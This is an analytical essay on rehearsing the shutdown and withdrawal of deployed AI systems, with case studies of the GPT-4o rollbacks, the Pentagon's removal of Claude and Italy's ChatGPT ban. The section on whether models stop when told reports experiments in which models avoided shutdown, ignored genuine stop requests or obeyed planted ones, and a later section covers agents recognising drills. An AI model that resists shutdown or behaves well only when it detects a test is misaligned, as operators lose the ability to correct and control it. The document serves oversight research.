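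Chemical plants, the post's main example, already have safety systems that respond to pressure, temperature or gas readings and can bring equipment to a safe state within seconds, whatever the AI is doing. In a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR, an AI controlled part of a plant for 35 days with such protections still in place. The post focuses more on the hours after the AI shuts down, when operators have to keep the plant running using ordinary instruments and written procedures.

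It would give the necessary powers to people already on shift. The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for the AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. Each plant would set a target, such as stable manual control within 30 minutes, and test it. It would also track error rates without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. After an incident, the AI would at first only give advice, while people ran the unit and compared their decisions with its recommendations.

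The post illustrates this with a fictional tabletop exercise on a distillation column. Participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find it would take considerably longer, and a junior operator realises they have never run it without the AI except in training slides. This outcome is plausible, but the author acknowledges that nobody has measured this kind of skill loss across the petrochemical industry. When a reader asked what one more drill would cost and achieve, the author agreed that this was worth working out and expected the answer to vary by sector.

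Three days won't suit every system, because the right length for a drill depends on how long a repair or replacement would take. If the supplier withdrew the refund agent's model and the retailer needed two weeks to move to another, passing a 72-hour drill would show only that the retailer could manage the first three days.

An older model can serve as a fallback without clerks, but it may fail for the same reason as the current one. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes one way this could happen. The paper proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, as a safeguard in case it becomes dangerously capable. One worry is that people come to depend on such a system before it manages to shut itself down. They could go back to an earlier model if the damage wasn't too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had made the shutdown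 possible, the earlier model might shut itself down too. More ordinary faults can also affect both models. If the retailer's current model follows a new kind of hidden instruction in customers' emails, last year's model may well follow it too, so a drill should test the fallback against the fault that made it necessary.

### What AI developers have planned and published

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case in *Deployment corrections* for preparing to withdraw a model after its release. They wrote for companies that offer powerful models through an interface they control. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can no longer restrict it.

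When a deployed model causes problems, its developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some applications, or shut the model down. Having several options is partly meant to make the decision easier, because a company that must choose between full service and none has a strong motive to wait for more evidence, particularly once customers have built products on the model.

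Most of the framework concerns preparation. The company writes a plan that sets out what triggers a withdrawal and who decides, and it trains its operators on events that are likely or would be severe. Customers in safety-critical work agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. Contracts should allow for emergency interruptions, because a guarantee of constant service could push a company to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

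In one of their invented incidents, a model starts giving unrelated answers between 1 and 2 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but a small group of essential customers keeps getting bad answers. The security team doesn't conclude that a hack has taken place until 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without waking anyone. The incident suggests that diagnosis may take up most of the response time when the authority to act is settled in advance.

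O'Brien and colleagues ask for training on the plan, which falls short of a live test. They also didn't know whether the tools developers had in 2023 would be enough to handle a range of catastrophes. As a sign that preparation helps, they mention that Microsoft's chief technology officer said it reduced red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot.

There is little evidence that developers now run such drills. None of the leading companies appears to have published times from a drill in which staff switched off a model customers were using. They may well practise in private, and cloud services routinely rehearse outages. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. If a developer's framework doesn't settle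 who may order a shutdown, the step in the second row of the retailer's table is likely to be slow for that developer too.

### What computing, banking and aviation have learned

Other industries have practised for much longer, and their records include results.

Netflix runs software that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build a service that survives the loss. In September 2014 Amazon restarted about a tenth of its rented servers to install a security fix. The restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those failed to restart. Netflix's repair software replaced them automatically, and customers saw no interruption. This is unusually good evidence for drills, because the emergency closely resembled what the company had been practising.

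GitLab, a company that stores software projects, had the opposite experience in January 2017. An engineer mistakenly deleted data from the main database, and the company then discovered that none of its five backup and copying methods was working reliably. One had been failing for some time, and the warning emails had never arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose. A single earlier attempt to restore a backup would have uncovered the problem.

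Unlike a reversibility drill, Netflix's kind of test checks that a service keeps running when parts of it fail. An AI agent that restarts itself on another server would pass that test but fail a shutdown drill. An operator who runs only Netflix's kind of test may be making the agent harder to stop, which is the robustness Sourbut warned about.

Banks have to plan for leaving the companies that run their computer systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires exit plans for services that support critical functions to be "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. British regulators expect banks to prepare for a sudden exit, such as the collapse of a supplier, as well as an orderly one. Published results from these tests are rare. The best-known British failure came from a real move in April 2018, when the bank TSB left the systems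 of its former owner, Lloyds, for a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed under real use and the bank did not get back to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that performance tests had covered only one of the two data centres. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. A company that had to withdraw an AI system at short notice could not count on having years to prepare or choosing the date, as TSB did.

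Airline pilots are the closest parallel to the five clerks who moved to other jobs, because they spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot. In a 2014 study, NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this carries over to office work, the returning clerks would remember how to issue a refund but struggle to judge an unusual claim, and a drill made up of easy requests would not reveal that difficulty.

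A failure of this kind can be fatal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had practised manual flying, but French investigators found that they had not been trained to do it at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

### What twelve clean drills prove

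If the retailer improves its plan and then passes twelve monthly drills in a row, the plan's failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With a 22% chance of failing each drill, the retailer would still pass all twelve about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
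| 299 | 1% |

At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years and 299 would take about 25. The refund agent would have changed many times by then, and a drill from month 3 tested an agent with no supplier login. If the retailer counts only the drills since the last important grant of access, it may have just two or three.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are a fair sample of real emergencies. The retailer's twelve drills all took place on quiet Wednesdays with the engineer at a desk. A real fault might happen in the week before Christmas, with twice the requests and half the staff. The retailer can't use easy drills, however many it runs, to put an upper limit on how often the plan would fail under those conditions.

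The time each step takes is more informative than whether the drill passed. If the agent stopped within five minutes in all twelve drills and the retailer can tolerate an hour, the margin is reassuring. A rise in decision time from 10 minutes to 50 would be a warning even if every drill passed. A single failure is also informative, because one drill is enough to prove that the warehouse shares the login.

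### Whether models stop when told to

The engineer in the drill ended the agent's process from outside, which did not require the agent's cooperation. Often an operator instead sends the agent a message telling it to stop, perhaps so that it can leave its work in order. Researchers have tested whether models comply with such messages.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reviews the earlier evidence, giving most attention to an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction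 took priority over everything else.

Much of this resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that the persistent resistance came largely from one model. He argues that such results are far from showing that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment still gives operators a good reason to test whether a stop order works as worded.

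The most recent results, from October 2026, cover many more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and observed what a model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 tests. The agent could ask the surrounding software to check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

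Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Results varied widely around these averages. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench, including a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In the last column, the researchers had planted a fake request in a file or query result, so agents should have ignored it.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
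|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a stop request, a model tends to either ignore some genuine requests or obey fake ones. Gemini was easy to stop, even for an outsider who could insert a sentence into a file. Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed almost no fake requests but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Its failures disappeared with the signature check. These results favor sending the retailer's stop orders through a channel that customers can't write to and that the agent can verify.

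On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came even after the agent had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. Some of these agents put the unfinished task first. Others seem to have been confused, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. The wording of the request also mattered. Telling the agent that its task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three collections. Agents sometimes hurried to finish when they were warned that they had nearly used up their budget and then ordered to stop.

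If a company sent a stop message to 1,000 agents, even a 0.3% noncompliance rate would leave about three still working, and a rate of 11.7% would leave 117. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to comply carried on with the task without formally refusing or postponing, so the company would have to check what its agents do as well as what they reply.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They blocked any task commands the models proposed in the benchmark tests, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish that a process has ended. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. All the goals came from the task itself, so the results provide little evidence about a model that had acquired harmful goals in training.

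Software can repeat tests on models thousands of times, which is one advantage they have over drills with people. On SWE-chat, four of the seven models had no failures in 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, each model's failure rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 50 sessions, and counting each session once raises that upper limit to about 6%.

### When a drill is recognisable

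A system that can tell a drill from an emergency might behave well only in the drill. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average, while SWE-chat scored 0.79, about the same as a reference set of genuine transcripts, so recordings of real work make a less obvious test. But the shutdown request was itself a clue, since the same SWE-chat sessions scored only 0.43 before it appeared. The models under test may have judged the transcripts differently from the two models that scored them.

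The refund agent can find out more easily because it reads the retailer's email, where the manager might announce the week of the drill. It's fairly easy to keep the plan out of the agent's reach, but harder to disguise signs of a drill, such as an engineer saving copies of everything the evening before. An operator can make it matter less whether the agent recognizes a drill by stopping the process and withdrawing the credentials from outside, since that part doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

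People recognise drills too. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through simulated emergencies. The pilots easily handled emergencies presented in the familiar form used in training, but responded more slowly and with much more variation when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly. Hiding the drill's date from the clerks makes the test slightly more realistic, though by the fourth drill they will probably suspect that any odd refund is part of a test.

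### What drills cost and what they can break

Bringing back five former clerks for four one-day drills a year would take 20 working days, and some customers would wait longer during each drill. This looks worthwhile compared with the loss of over $19,000 that the first drill revealed. The choice is harder for a hospital or power company, because a full drill puts patients or customers at some risk in order to reduce a risk that may never materialise.

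Drills can also cause the failure they are meant to prevent. Google's engineers once blocked access to one test database out of about a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the change, but this failed because nobody had tested the reversal beforehand. They restored access within an hour by another, tested method. In 1986, the reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of its protections.

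The retailer can test its procedure for restoring the system before it switches anything off, decide in advance what conditions would end the drill, and leave its other safeguards running. It should also protect the stop procedure itself, because an attacker who learns how to trigger it could shut down the refund department. Where a full drill would be too dangerous, an operator can combine partial drills with a simulator, as airlines do, though some dependencies will stay hidden.

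### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think it presents a risk. Under Article 20, a provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

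None of these articles expressly requires anyone to rehearse a shutdown, or to show that people could do the work afterwards. Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, and those tests could cover the stop button. Training for overseers could also include a drill. But the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and an agent that only handles refunds would probably fall outside them. EU law requires banks to have tested plans for leaving a critical computing supplier, so it is stricter about that than about stopping a high-risk AI system.

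The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would make the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and companies that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider requiring gradual measures, including switching operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier model.

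The bill would not require companies to rehearse shutdowns. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which might recommend drills. It would have to verify a shutdown, by audit, inspection or similar means, only after ordering one, so the first shutdown the government checked could be in a real emergency. A company that discovered a technical defect in its off switch would not violate the bill if it repaired the defect within 30 days. This removes one reason to avoid looking for defects, but the bill would not require companies to look.

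Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu, its sponsor, wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. He and a Republican colleague had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test, but the bill's definition of an incident excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The same exclusion could apply to drills, so a company might not have to tell anyone if a model ignored a shutdown order during one.

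## Cases in which a working AI system was withdrawn or rolled back

Organisations sometimes withdraw AI systems that many people use, and each withdrawal is an unplanned test of correction delay. The dates show roughly how long people took to notice a problem, make a decision and carry it out, although nobody timed these stages as they would in a drill. OpenAI replaced versions of the same model in April and August 2025. The April replacement stayed in place, but the August one drew so much protest that within about a day OpenAI promised to reverse it.

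### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

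OpenAI finished rolling back the sycophantic GPT‑4o update about five days after the release began, and it took about three of those days to notice the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If half of them sent the faulty model one message each, it gave 250 million replies before the rollback finished. Most of those replies probably mattered little, but the rollback changed only later answers and could not help anyone who had already quit a job on the model's advice.

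OpenAI had some warning before the release, because a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, a small group of users liked the update, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The retailer's managers made a similar mistake when they approved each of the refund agent's powers separately.

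Once OpenAI's staff had noticed the fault, they faced few obstacles to rolling back the new version. The company controlled the service and still had the earlier version, and users had had only a few days to get used to the new one.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts as they received the new model. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. By noon Pacific time the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again.

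*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest's hashtag, #Keep4o, over nine days that August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work, with 6% doing both. One user with a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Others objected mainly to OpenAI taking away their choice. The posts about attachment fit Sourbut's expectation that it would make AI systems harder to withdraw. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind losing the model had no reason to use the hashtag, so the study shows why some people protested but not how common their feelings were.

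OpenAI could replace the model quickly in both April and August. The outcomes probably differed because of how long people had used the version it removed. The sycophantic update was a few days old, whereas GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. The April rollback also returned users to a model they already knew, while in August they had to adapt to a new one.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work, that newer models now offered more of the warmth they liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 0.1% of whom would be 700,000 people. If OpenAI counted free users, who had not regained access to GPT-4o in August, the percentage also understates how popular the model was among people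 who could choose it.

Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse the removal, which came 190 days after the first attempt and with two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) studied 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a technically newer version may not be an effective replacement for its users. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers, but on 17 February it removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available to developers was from November 2024.

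Wu also describes a step short of withdrawal. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This restricted GPT-4o where OpenAI saw the most risk. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A developer may therefore have a safety reason to withdraw a model from the users who most want to keep it.

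The August reversal is still weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI had presented the change as a product improvement and had little to lose by bringing the old model back. A company that believed a model was causing serious harm would have much stronger reasons to keep it off.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic's models from its systems. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

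| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February to 3 March | President Trump and Hegseth label Anthropic a supply chain risk, order all federal agencies to stop using its products, and ban defence contractors from doing business with it. |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which means by 2 September. |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the department's label. |
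| Early June | The department is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI. |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down the wider measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. |
| 10 September | A senior official estimates that about 90% of the classified work has moved to other models. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion of Claude from the department's systems by two votes to one. |
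| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. |

The BBC's report came 213 days after the removal order, 33 days past the order's deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises the BBC's explanation that the removal ran late because Claude was part of many systems. One of them was Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence.

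In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. By 10 September, Michael had also said that staff moved all the Maven work "months ago". So Maven, the best-known use, did not account for the last month of delay. The department has not published a list of what did.

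The courts seem to have affected the scope of the withdrawal more than its speed. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had used two different laws. In San Francisco, the judge called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court's final order blocked the ban as it applied to other agencies and to contractors' unrelated business. But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Washington court had already declined to suspend the supply chain risk label under the second law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that court's reluctance to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".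 By late September, Anthropic was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Officials and suppliers have described the switch as painless. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told an interviewer that it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael thought that Maven's users preferred newer ChatGPT models. Both had reasons to present the change favourably, and neither gave figures for the speed or accuracy of analysts' work before and after it.

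The seven months also included replacing Claude, not just shutting it off. Staff could presumably have cut it off much sooner if they had been willing to lose the work it did. The department kept using a product that it had formally labelled a security risk. That was a long exposure if the risk was as serious as the label implied, but the department may have had little reason to hurry if the label mainly reflected a contract dispute, as the San Francisco court's ruling suggests.

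### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI published figures on how quickly people's work recovered. Researchers did estimate the recovery in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there within about a day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and age checks.

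The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for ways to avoid internet restrictions and use of the anonymity network Tor both increased, so part of the recovery may have come from programmers getting round the block rather than from working as well without AI.

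The two-day figure is also uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few firms would have rebuilt their procedures around it.

### Authority to stop and a workable alternative

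Officials at the Pentagon had the authority to order Claude's removal, but they had to wait for replacements. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) treats the authority to change course and the practical ability to do so as separate conditions. The first, *authoritative corrigibility*, requires that evidence of a problem can reach someone who has to respond and has the power to change what happens. The second, *retained option value*, is the practical scope for changing course after an organisation has committed itself, such as by switching to another supplier, using a simpler process, or ending the AI's role while keeping the service running.

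Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In the second, moving to another system would be easy, but nobody is obliged to consider a well-supported complaint. A better fallback would help only the first hospital. The second needs a clear rule about who must respond to complaints.

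In April 2025, OpenAI met both conditions once its staff recognised the fault. In August it had the authority and a replacement, but some users did not accept the replacement. The Pentagon resembled the first hospital, at least if it wanted to continue its AI-supported analysis. Other companies offered capable models, but staff were still testing them three months after the order. Tran therefore considers a list of alternative suppliers or a contractual right to leave weaker evidence than a tested migration, a funded plan for continuing the service, or staff who still have the necessary expertise.

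Tran also warns that a change of supplier doesn't prove that an organisation can learn from its mistakes, since the organisation may have switched for unrelated reasons. The Pentagon's decision followed a dispute over contract terms, so it provides little evidence about how quickly the department would act if its own analysts reported that a model was making dangerous errors.

### Whether people can still do the work

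When a hospital introduces an AI tool, its doctors are a good fallback because they already know how to work without it, but they may get worse at this over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

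In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find growths. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

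| Period | AI assistance | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

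The study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, yet the last row of the table shows a lower rate with AI than before the centres had it. A change in patients or workload that lowered detection generally would explain this better than a loss of skill alone. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Some doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, which could make them less attentive on days without it.

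If the effect is real, a hospital that turns off its AI might expect to find adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients, as it did before adopting the AI, but find them in only 224. The doctors in the study continued to perform many examinations without AI, so occasional practice may not prevent this decline. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested both groups without it, would show much more clearly whether the effect is real.

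People who practise with AI may also never learn the skill themselves. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the loss.

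The retailer's five former clerks may get slower at judging refund requests, and anyone it hires after month 12 may never have judged one without the agent. A list of staff assigned to the fallback team would not show either problem.

### Where the time went

The table below compares the four withdrawals. Technical delay is the time needed to change the software or cut off access. Organisational delay is the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and rearrange their work. Political delay is the time added by users, courts or governments that oppose a change or set conditions on it.

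| Case | Technical delay | Organisational delay | Political delay | Did the withdrawal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 24 hours for the full rollback | About three days to notice and decide | None apparent | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Little, since removal came with the GPT-5 launch | None apparent | 190 days between the first removal and the final one | Only the second time |
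| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Part of the seven months | The rest of the seven months, with no published breakdown | None apparent for the Pentagon's own removal | Yes, as of October |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About a day | About two working days, by one disputed estimate | None apparent before the block | For four weeks, though some users got round it |

A faster off switch would have saved at most a day or so in three of these cases. The Pentagon's case is harder to judge, because staff had to connect new models to each system and check that analysts could work with them. The whole process would have taken less time if staff had done some of this work before the order.

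Political pressure restored GPT-4o but caused the withdrawal at the Pentagon. An operator may therefore have to remove a system at short notice even when it works well and its users want to keep it. In Italy, the regulator's decision gave programmers almost no time to prepare.

### What a drill would have revealed

If OpenAI had rehearsed restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, it would have learned that a rollback takes about a day, but not how long it takes to notice the fault, which was the slower step, because everyone in the drill would have known about the fault from the start. To test detection, OpenAI could have given staff a deliberately sycophantic version among several ordinary ones and checked whether the release process caught it.

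A technical drill would also have missed users' reaction to losing GPT-4o in August. OpenAI might have learned more by removing the model from a small share of accounts for a week and recording how many people complained, cancelled or asked for it back. Even a survey could have revealed users' attachment to the model, though people may not know in advance how much they will miss it.

The Pentagon could have switched off Claude in one office for a day and listed everything that stopped working. Repeating this in other offices would probably have uncovered many of the systems that later slowed the removal. The 72-hour test would have been less informative, because analysts might manage for three days by letting work pile up and still need months to move to another model. The department could also have tested a second supplier without foreseeing the contract dispute, which no drill would have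 revealed.

Loss of skill is the hardest of these obstacles to detect in a short exercise. A hospital would need about 825 examinations before the change and 825 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% at the 5% significance level. The four Polish centres together did only 648 without AI in three months. A one-day drill could show that doctors can still perform a colonoscopy, but not whether they miss more adenomas. To detect that, a hospital would have to keep recording results from regular days without AI.

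### Why public cases are a poor sample

Withdrawals become public when they affect a well-known product or cause a dispute. A company that replaces an internal agent over a weekend without trouble has no reason to announce it, so the public record may make withdrawal look harder than it usually is. Other omissions make it look easier. The record excludes systems that managers considered removing but kept because they decided the business could not cope without them. It also excludes migrations that never finish, so the average length of the completed ones is misleadingly short.

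The four cases also provide more evidence about dependence on AI systems than about the access an agent can accumulate. ChatGPT mostly answered people's questions, and blocking it in Italy did not require OpenAI to recover payments or revoke logins to other companies' systems. Claude was built into the Pentagon's software, but public accounts do not list its permissions there. None of the cases began with an AI system causing a sudden catastrophe, and there is no sign that any of the models tried to prevent its own removal.
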